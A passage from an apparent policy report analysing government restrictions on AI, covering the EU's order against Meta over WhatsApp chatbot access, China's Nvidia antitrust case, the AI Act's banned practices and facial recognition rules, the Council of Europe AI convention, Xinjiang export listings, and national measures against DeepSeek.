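Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. The Commission sent Meta a second set of charges in April 2026 and ordered it to restore access on 9 June. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Ribera described the fee as so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors". She gave no further details.

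The June order is an interim measure. To impose one, the Commission needs only an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The lower standard makes sense in a fast-moving market, because a chatbot company could close before a final decision could help it.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for WhatsApp's business service. The objection has some merit because OpenAI can afford to pay and heavy use of chatbots costs Meta money. But the order restores the earlier terms, under which certain messages were free, and Meta accepted those terms before it had so much to gain from excluding rivals. If the Commission keeps rejecting Meta's fees, it will eventually have to explain what fee it would accept.

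The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee restored real access. The main investigation is still open and has no deadline. The order lasts until that investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said in June that it would appeal.

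The Commission took about six months to issue its order, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models within days of their release. Meta saw the charges and could answer them before the order, and it can challenge the published reasons in court. Six months was fast for a competition case, but it would be too long if criminals were using a model to attack hospitals.

### The charge of discrimination

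Six of the seven gatekeepers in the April review have American parent companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Booking, whose platform operates from Amsterdam. The seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese. American politicians therefore see the Digital Markets Act as a rule against American companies, and they objected to the EU's AI Act in much the same way.

*US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that 25 members of Congress had written to President Trump to complain that the EU's digital policies unfairly target American companies. The lawmakers asked for an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

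Days later, Trump announced such an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He was reacting to an €890 million fine on Google under the Act. The fine concerned search rankings and "anti-steering", which means stopping app developers from directing customers to offers elsewhere (Campbell, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, 2026). Neither practice was mainly about AI, but the Act now covers the cloud services that much AI runs on.

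In August 2025, Trump had warned more broadly that countries with digital taxes or rules could face tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. That December, the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral. The chip threat also weakens the American case for export controls, because a government that withholds chips over a dispute about app stores is not acting to protect national security.

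The Commission replied in 2025 that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market, and it maintains that the rules apply equally to all companies. It has continued to enforce them. In its April 2026 review it left the gatekeeper criteria unchanged, and in December, less than five months after Trump announced the investigation, it designated two more American services.

The number of American companies subject to the Act is weak evidence of discrimination because American companies lead most of the markets it covers. Other governments have similar concerns about the same companies. Japan and the United Kingdom have adopted laws on digital platforms, and an American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

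Critics have a better argument about which services the Act covers. It does not cover music streaming, so it does not apply to Sweden's Spotify, one of the few European companies with a comparable audience. The EU can reply that Spotify does not control access to customers as an app store does. That is plausible, but lawmakers chose which services to cover, and their choice happened to spare a European company.

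In the WhatsApp case, one of the main beneficiaries of an order against an American company was another American company, OpenAI. This is hard to explain if the Commission's aim was to hold back American AI.

### China's case against Nvidia

A government could also use competition law to retaliate against another country. In 2020 Nvidia needed China's approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects thousands of processors. China's market regulator approved the $7 billion purchase on seven conditions and kept two of them secret. The five public conditions cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other products, open-source software and protecting information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms.

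The regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024. Nine months later it preliminarily found that the company had broken Chinese competition law and the Mellanox conditions. Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the regulator had not yet published final conclusions.

The timing of the case suggests retaliation. China opened it a week after the United States announced new chip controls, and released the preliminary finding while the two countries' trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. China had also opened an antitrust case against Google in February 2025, on the day new American tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it that September.

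China's conduct makes the supply complaint less convincing. While the regulator was investigating whether Nvidia had supplied Chinese customers fairly, other officials were discouraging those customers from buying its chips.

There is also evidence that the competition concern is real. Nvidia accepted the conditions more than two years before the American chip controls began, so China did not invent them in response to the controls. Nvidia also leads the market for AI chips and has sold weaker chips to Chinese customers than to others, which could breach a promise of equal treatment.

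Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with American export controls. If so, the company cannot end the breach, because supplying its best chips to China would break American law. A case that punishes a company for something only its government can change looks mainly like pressure on that government. A final decision based on conduct Nvidia controls, such as making customers buy network equipment with its chips, would be better evidence of a competition concern.

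The secret conditions make the case harder to judge. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, said on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia, to win approval, had agreed to keep critical technology out of the United States. He cited a closed interview with the company's top lawyer but did not name the technology, and Nvidia declined to comment. If he is right, China used a competition power to influence where a foreign company kept its technology, which would be economic rivalry.

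### Economic rivalry as an argument against restrictions

Governments rarely give economic rivalry as their official reason for restricting AI. A government that admits it is holding back another country's companies gives that country a grievance and its own allies little reason to help. Laws also seldom accept economic rivalry as a ground for restrictions, so officials tend to cite security instead. Even when the United States let Nvidia sell chips to China for a share of the revenue, it kept the sales within a system of security controls.

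Economic rivalry is much easier to use as a reason for removing rules than for imposing them. A government that lifts a restriction at home does not have to justify the change to foreign buyers or a trade tribunal, and can present it as a benefit to its own companies.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump argued that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that American companies need freedom from burdensome state laws to win it. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for proposing to Congress a national law that would override many state AI laws but not others, including those on child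 safety.

The argument has some force, since a company that has to follow fifty different sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could spend on engineers. The order stressed the cost to start-ups, but California's and New York's safety laws already exempt nearly all start-ups from their heaviest duties. The order also singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, warning that it might force models to produce false results. That objection concerns accuracy and would hold even without competition from China.

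An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so either the task force has to persuade a court or Congress has to act. New York and Illinois have adopted AI safety laws since the order.

The American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales abroad on the grounds of economic rivalry. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

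Every package in the programme must still comply with export controls, which are security rules. Indonesia, for example, could be a natural customer, but an exporter would usually need a licence under the November 2026 rule to send advanced chips there. An Indonesian ministry that bought the whole package would also depend on one foreign government for its chips, cloud services and models.

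## Judging a restriction justified by human rights

Whether a restriction justified by human rights applies depends on what someone does to a person with an AI system. The size of the company, the compute behind the model and the user's nationality usually make no difference. For example, the EU's AI Act bans a call centre from using software to judge from its employees' voices whether they are angry, but the ban does not cover using the same software on callers. Lawmakers protected the employees because people find it hard to refuse an employer, whereas a caller can hang up.

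A rule triggered by a particular use of AI stays narrow, because companies can still sell the software for other uses. It also covers simple systems that would not worry a safety regulator. A crude program that scores tenants on their social behaviour can cause someone to lose their home, even if it took little compute to train.

### The test for limiting a right

Governments may limit most human rights under certain conditions. The three-part test that the Global Network Initiative applies to expression also governs privacy, the right that AI surveillance affects most directly. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, a limit on privacy must rest on a published law clear enough for people to foresee when officials may act. The legitimate aims for limiting privacy include national security, the prevention of crime and the country's economic well-being. The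 measure must also be necessary, meaning that a milder one would not meet the need, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to facial recognition in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police probably used facial recognition to identify him from images online, and again to find and arrest him on the metro days later. The Court strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough. It ruled that using such intrusive technology was not necessary against a peaceful demonstrator who had endangered nobody. Preventing crime was on the list of aims, so the case shows that naming an acceptable aim does little to justify a measure that goes too far.

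A ban on an AI use can itself limit someone's rights. For example, the EU's new ban on AI-made sexual images of real people restricts expression, but it should pass the test fairly easily because it does not apply when the person shown has consented.

### The AI Act's banned uses

Article 5 of the AI Act now bans ten practices.

| Banned use | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if this distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
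| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same condition |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
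| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |
| Making realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | The person's consent |
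| Making child sexual abuse material | Defences in national law |

The Commission originally proposed four bans, on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits EU data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in the debate that lengthened the list. Lawmakers also extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. This change fits the human rights justification, because a landlord's blacklist can harm a tenant as much as a city council's.

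The bans' conditions vary in how well they fit a human rights justification. Enforcing the ban on face scraping requires no proof of harm, because taking the image is itself the wrong. The ban on manipulation requires significant harm, which makes it closer to a safety rule, and it leaves out software that regularly tricks people into small purchases they regret. The ban on crime prediction leaves out more. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries is also generally outside the ban because it assesses places, although officers may then stop more of the people who live there.

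According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the EU used its data protection power to apply its bans on live identification, biometric categorisation and crime prediction to the police. Because Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on policing and Ireland has a partial one, these bans do not bind the Danish police and bind the Irish police only in part.

The two newest bans, on sexual images and child abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that member governments and the European Parliament added both during negotiations, as neither was in the Commission's proposal. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system's design makes that result foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not added reasonable safeguards.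 A user breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody built it to undress people. The part of the rule about design works like a product safety requirement, and a developer can comply by fixing the system.

The Commission published guidelines on the original bans in February 2025, but they are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so courts will decide what "significant harm" or "solely" means.

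### Live facial recognition by police

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, along with other live systems that identify people at a distance by physical traits such as the way they walk. WilmerHale notes that the ban covers use, not sale. This suits a human rights rule, since a system that isn't being used doesn't invade anyone's privacy. The drawback is that a police force that installs the system for a permitted purpose can then easily use it for other purposes.

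Police may use live recognition for the purposes listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a copy of the provision:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder or drug trafficking, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

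Police can use the system for these purposes only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and that state can allow less than the Act does, or nothing. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and limit how long and where they use it and whom they look for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, and the decision binds the police. In an emergency, officers can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, and nobody may take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the system's output alone.

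These conditions closely follow the human rights test. The national law provides the legal basis, the three purposes are the legitimate aims, and the judge examines necessity and proportionality in the particular case.

The ban covers only live identification, which limits its effect on a Hungarian law of March 2025. The law let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, which critics expected to include the Budapest Pride march. The maximum penalty was a fine of 200,000 forints, about €500, so the offence fell far below the Act's four-year threshold. Police would therefore have broken the ban by matching faces as the crowd passed, but not by photographing the march and running the search a week later.

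The Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk instead. Police will generally need approval for each search for a suspect, except when they first try to identify one from objective facts linked to the offence. The Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027. Existing EU law on police data already limits such searches to what is strictly necessary. But a protester who fears being recognised a month later has less reason to care whether the search is live than the Act suggests.

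The ban also does not cover private use. A supermarket that compares its customers with a list of suspected shoplifters is subject to general data protection law, which tightly restricts biometric identification but does not require a judge's approval.

### Live recognition and national security

Because the Act excludes national security, the ban covers little beyond ordinary policing. A detective who uses station cameras to look for a terrorism suspect needs a judge's approval, but an intelligence officer doing the same does not, unless national law requires it.

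The AI Act's national security exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on the agency using it, so a police force cannot claim it for a murder inquiry. Under the Act's recitals, a system used for both national security and ordinary policing must also follow the rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. However, the AI Act's exclusion has its own wording, and the Court has yet to decide how far that ruling narrows it.

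### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Its Framework Convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty does not ban any use, but each country must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries must also ensure that people affected by systems that could significantly affect human rights can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority.

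Public authorities and companies acting for them must follow the convention. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. Norway chose to apply the principles and the EU did so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. An employer's hiring software could therefore face very different rules in two countries that both comply with the convention. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links the convention's treatment of companies to its origin as a negotiated international treaty. The negotiators included the United States, Canada and Japan, whose laws on private business differ from Europe's.

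The convention excludes national defence altogether. A country does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that the country respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) adds that security measures that interfere with rights must still have a basis in law and, where human rights treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

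Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), from an international law blog, calls the convention's treatment of security services a "blanket exemption". The phrase is fair for the convention's own duties, such as documentation, complaints and independent oversight, which governments do not have to apply to those services. It goes too far if it suggests that the services have no human rights duties, though the remaining duties depend on which other treaties a country has joined. Someone in Norway can take a complaint about the country's intelligence service to the European Court of Human Rights, but an American cannot do the same because the United States does not belong to that system.

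According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 20 countries and the EU have signed. They include Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or Russia. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory has done so.

The convention is not yet in force. According to a Council of Europe summary, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country is listed separately in the register. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

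### The Xinjiang listings

Governments also restrict trade on human rights grounds. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese bodies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) stated that they were implicated in mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region. Twenty were police bodies, including a police college, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

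The legal ground was that these bodies acted against American foreign policy interests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 counts the protection of human rights as part of foreign policy, so officials did not have to make a national security case. They needed "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that each body was involved. The published rule gives one explanation for all 28 and does not describe what any single company did, and the public had no chance to comment beforehand. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one.

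Unlike the AI Act's bans, the listing covers almost everything a listed body might buy. Exporters need a licence for all goods, software and technology under the US export regulations, with a presumption of refusal for all but a few categories, such as equipment that protects against chemical or biological agents. The restriction affects SenseTime's medical imaging work as well as its police contracts. An official could defend this breadth on the grounds that money and chips move easily within a company. But the listing does not stop SenseTime from selling facial recognition to the police in Xinjiang if it can do so without American supplies.

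Evidence of the effect is limited. Within days of the listing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2019). Listing did not stop the companies from growing. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. Revenue might have risen faster without the restriction, but most of the company's customers were in China and many of its parts had other suppliers. None of this shows whether surveillance in Xinjiang decreased, which is what a human rights measure should achieve.

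China's foreign ministry denied the abuses, called the listing interference in China's internal affairs and demanded that it be withdrawn. In 2021 China adopted a law against foreign sanctions that allows it to punish those who help carry them out. In February 2025 it blacklisted PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. A company that sells in both China and the United States can therefore face a penalty from one government for obeying the other.

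### EU controls on surveillance exports

The EU's control on surveillance exports depends on the buyer's intended use. Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers surveillance tools that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority warns it that the tools may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that they are intended for such uses, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence, according to the National Law Review. The rule does not list any countries or companies.

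The EU control on cyber-surveillance exports fits its stated reason better than the American listing does, but it covers less. According to WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls* (2024), a cyber-surveillance item must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. Facial recognition software also unlocks phones and checks passports, so it does not automatically qualify. Police cameras on a public street may not be covert. Yet people in Xinjiang knew about many of the cameras there, and this did not make the surveillance less oppressive.

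The rule also relies on exporters to scrutinise their customers, even though doing so can lose them sales. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found that use of the new control "has been limited to date". That could mean that few companies try to sell such tools to repressive governments, or that few report it. National authorities could help outsiders tell which by publishing how many notifications they receive.

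Companies can also move their sales to a country without the control. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* notes that the United Kingdom has not adopted the control and that the United States has no equivalent for unlisted tools. The American government can instead list a buyer, as it did over Xinjiang, but only after identifying it.

### Selective use against rivals

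Critics object that governments invoke human rights selectively, when a rival violates them. The 2019 listing gives this objection some support, because it hit several of China's strongest AI companies during a trade war, days before negotiators met in Washington. In June 2020 President Trump told Axios that he had held off on sanctions against Chinese officials over Xinjiang because he was negotiating a trade deal. If trade talks can delay human rights sanctions, other governments will suspect that trade disputes can also lead to human rights restrictions.

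A human rights accusation can be true even if the government making it applies it selectively. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uighurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. The US Commerce Department has also put companies from friendly countries on its Entity List. In November 2021 it added the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, whose tools governments had used against journalists and activists. In February 2024 it added Sandvine, a Canadian-founded company whose equipment had helped Egypt monitor and censor the internet. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company changed its leadership and withdrew from dozens of countries.

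Sandvine's listing is the better model for drafters because the company could see which conduct had caused it and stop that conduct. A Chinese company is less free to refuse the police at home, so a listing is less likely to change its behaviour. Publishing the conditions for removal from the list would at least show other governments that the company was listed for its conduct, not its nationality.

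The objection has less force against bans on use, because they bind the government that adopts them. The AI Act restricts French and German police as well as Chinese software. But its bans cover only sale and use in the EU, so a European company can develop emotion recognition for schools as long as it sells only to schools elsewhere. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, had won a contract to supply facial recognition to the Shanghai police. A similar contract today would not breach Article 5 of the AI Act, and the dual-use rule would apply only if the system met its definition of covert surveillance. A government that bans a use as a violation of human dignity has difficulty explaining why the ban protects only people at home.

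### Security exemptions and the gravest cases

National security exemptions can exclude the worst abuses from rules meant to protect people. Security services work in secret, and their mistakes can lead to detention or death, whereas someone may miss a promotion because of an employer's emotion-reading software. China describes its campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. If a party to the Council of Europe convention built a similar surveillance system and gave the same reason, it could claim that the convention's duties on documentation, complaints and oversight did not apply.

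Defenders reply, correctly, that older human rights law still covers these cases, and that law has sometimes worked. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the system British intelligence services used to intercept communications in bulk. But campaigners could bring the first of the cases behind that ruling, in 2013, only because Edward Snowden had leaked details of the surveillance. People rarely challenge an AI system they don't know about, so the documentation and oversight that the convention requires would help most in the area where governments may leave them out.

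The second defence is that governments would have refused to join without an exemption. That is probably true of the convention, and the EU could not have gone much further in the AI Act because its treaties leave national security to the member states. These constraints are a reason to accept a compromise, but they do not make secret surveillance less dangerous.

A narrower exemption was also possible. The AI Act already lets police use live recognition against terrorist threats, and in an emergency they can start before getting approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. If police can work under that rule, a national parliament could require its intelligence service to seek approval in the same way from a judge who sits in secret, and to keep records that an independent inspector can read. The service could still hide its operations from the public and its targets, but it could no longer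 decide on its own that the law did not apply.

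## One product under several reasons: DeepSeek and a worked example

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days its chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Data protection authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the chatbot to protect personal data, while Taiwan, Australia and the United States restricted it on security grounds.

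DeepSeek's app and website send everything a user types to the company. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a university or a ministry can run a model on its own computers and send nothing to China. Governments disagreed about whether to restrict running the models this way.

### Privacy measures

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it kept them in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante found that the website still worked for registered users. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) used Article 58 of the GDPR to forbid DeepSeek from processing the data of anyone in Italy. It listed several breaches,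 none of which required the Garante to show that Chinese officials had read anyone's chats: the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data, the company had no representative in the EU, and it stored data in China without the required safeguards.

The Garante had treated an American company, OpenAI, in much the same way. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts that the regulator stopped ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users keep their data out of training.

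South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced on 17 February 2025 that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads. The company had admitted overlooking some of the country's privacy rules, according to The Star's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). The Commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of them, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received complete prompts.

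By then DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts, added an age check and let users opt out of training. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) explains that the Commission then issued a "corrective recommendation", which is not binding but has the force of a correction order if the company accepts it within ten days. DeepSeek had to delete the prompts it had already sent, find a legal ground for transfers abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after the suspension. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the company's acceptance as partial, so the Commission apparently did not insist on every point before the app returned.

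The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, in coordination with the authorities of three other German states. The two companies had to review the notice but could decide to keep the app.

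Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could count as illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. The objection is fair, but the commissioner had few other options against a company that had no office in the EU and had ignored the request.

Italy treated the storage of user data in China as a failure of data security, while Berlin treated it as an unlawful transfer. Christakis and Raj question whether the transfer rules apply when users send their data directly to a foreign company. If they don't, Berlin loses the only ground it gave, but Italy's order still has several others.

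### Security measures

Taiwan banned DeepSeek only for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, under 2019 principles on products that endanger national cybersecurity. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs attributes its concern about leaks to DeepSeek's Chinese origin. Premier Cho Jung-tai added worries about copyright, censorship and bias, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. These extra reasons do not fit the ban's scope, since a censored answer misleads a private citizen as much as a tax official.

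Australia's home affairs secretary banned DeepSeek from government systems on 4 February 2025. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that she cited its "extensive collection of data" and its exposure to orders from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law. Only security and regulatory work can justify an exemption, which makes the ban stricter than Australia's 2023 ban on TikTok. South Australia adopted the same ban for its agencies but excluded open-source models that an agency runs on its own systems, if the code is open to inspection and the agency takes precautions. This exclusion fits the stated reason because a model run locally does not send data to DeepSeek.

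The American order goes further. The Department of Homeland Security issued it in late July 2026 and made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any tools built on its models. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the order covers contractors and subcontractors. The department feared that data would reach China and that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws. Only the second fear justifies banning a model that runs entirely on an American server.

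DHS's published evidence of flaws concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is weak support for a ban on the models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will struggle to find DeepSeek inside other companies' software, which makes the ban's wide scope hard to enforce. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order, in late July, to request an exception, and that period ended before the companies that sell such software could read the notice.

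| Measure | Legal power | Who it covers | Exceptions | How DeepSeek could get it lifted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | GDPR, Article 58 | Everyone in Italy | None | Meet the GDPR's requirements, or appeal to a court | Still in force in January 2026 |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | Public, for new downloads | People who already had the app | Accept and carry out the recommendations | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
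| Germany | GDPR, Article 46, and a Digital Services Act notice | Users of the apps in Germany | Website | Stop the transfers or protect the data to EU standards | Request to Apple and Google, June 2025 |
| Taiwan | 2019 cybersecurity principles | Public bodies, state companies, critical infrastructure | Universities and research institutions, with approval | No conditions given | Open-ended |
| Australia | Protective security direction | Federal departments and agencies | Security and regulatory work | No conditions given | On the list of directions in 2026 |
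| United States | 2018 supply chain law | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Case by case, at an agency's request | Respond to officials or go to court | Order of July 2026 |

### Who is covered, and whether the company can fix the problem

These measures suggest that privacy authorities protect the whole public and let the company correct its conduct, while security officials protect government systems and rarely offer the company a way to have the restriction lifted. Part of the explanation is legal. A government can restrict its own devices by internal instruction, but it needs a law to keep a private citizen from using an app. Privacy law gives regulators power over anyone who handles personal data, and it imposes duties that a company can start to fulfil.

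South Korea is the best comparison because both reasons were used there. While the Commission was dealing with DeepSeek, several ministries, including defence, foreign affairs and trade, restricted the chatbot on their own networks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. South Korea's relations with China were the same for the ministries and the Commission, so those relations cannot explain why only the Commission negotiated.

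Italy is an exception to the pattern, because DeepSeek could have got its ban lifted there but has not done so. The company appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, which dealt with one of the Garante's complaints. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated more in Seoul because the Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement and the company had stronger commercial reasons to stay. A chance to comply makes little difference to a company that treats the market as optional.

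The Berlin commissioner's complaint was hard to fix because it concerned the Chinese authorities' wide powers to obtain data from Chinese companies, which were also the Australian government's main concern. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law, so it would have to keep Germans' data out of China or leave the German market. A privacy measure can be almost as hard to satisfy as a security measure when both concern a foreign government's power.

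Security measures can also end. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant from its systems in April 2024 because it feared that data would reach unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 it announced that staff would get Copilot with extra data protections. Australia has used the same power against both DeepSeek and flaws in network equipment from the American company Cisco. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* shows that agencies had to install updates on the Cisco equipment and could then keep it. Officials can accept a repair when they object to a flaw in the product, but an update can't change which government has power over the supplier.

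Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services for everyone, not just on government devices, partly on security grounds, according to the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*. It also mentions these governments' efforts to control information, which explain a ban covering the whole public better than a fear of spying does.

Relations with China clearly affected which governments acted. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, was the first government to restrict DeepSeek on security grounds. Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic, all American allies, later restricted official use too. By contrast, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, although these figures partly reflect the absence of American rivals there. A security reason can still be valid when relations are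 hostile, since a government has more to fear from spying by a rival than by a friend. But this also makes one country's ban weak evidence of how risky the product would be elsewhere.

China's government objected to both kinds of measure. After the privacy suspension, it urged South Korea not to "politicize" trade issues, GZERO Media reported, and in October 2026 it repeated its usual complaint that Washington defines national security too broadly. Still, the privacy rationale gave DeepSeek a concern it could address in South Korea.

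### A worked example

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company earns $200 million a year, publishes the weights and offers the model in the EU and the United States. The model does not rank among the world's ten best.

The company has used five times the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so it has the heavier duties even though it publishes the weights. Its low revenue does not affect these duties, but it makes the maximum fine larger in proportion. The Act sets the maximum at 3 per cent of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the company's $200 million is $6 million, so its maximum is €15 million, about 8 per cent of a year's revenue.

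The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois do not apply, because they start above 10²⁶ operations, twice what the company used. The model also meets none of the three tests in China's draft export rules, which are 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place in the top ten. The EU's gatekeeper rules do not apply either, because the company is too small and its model is not one of the listed services.

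The table changes one figure at a time. It assumes that the Chinese draft becomes final and that all three state laws are in force.

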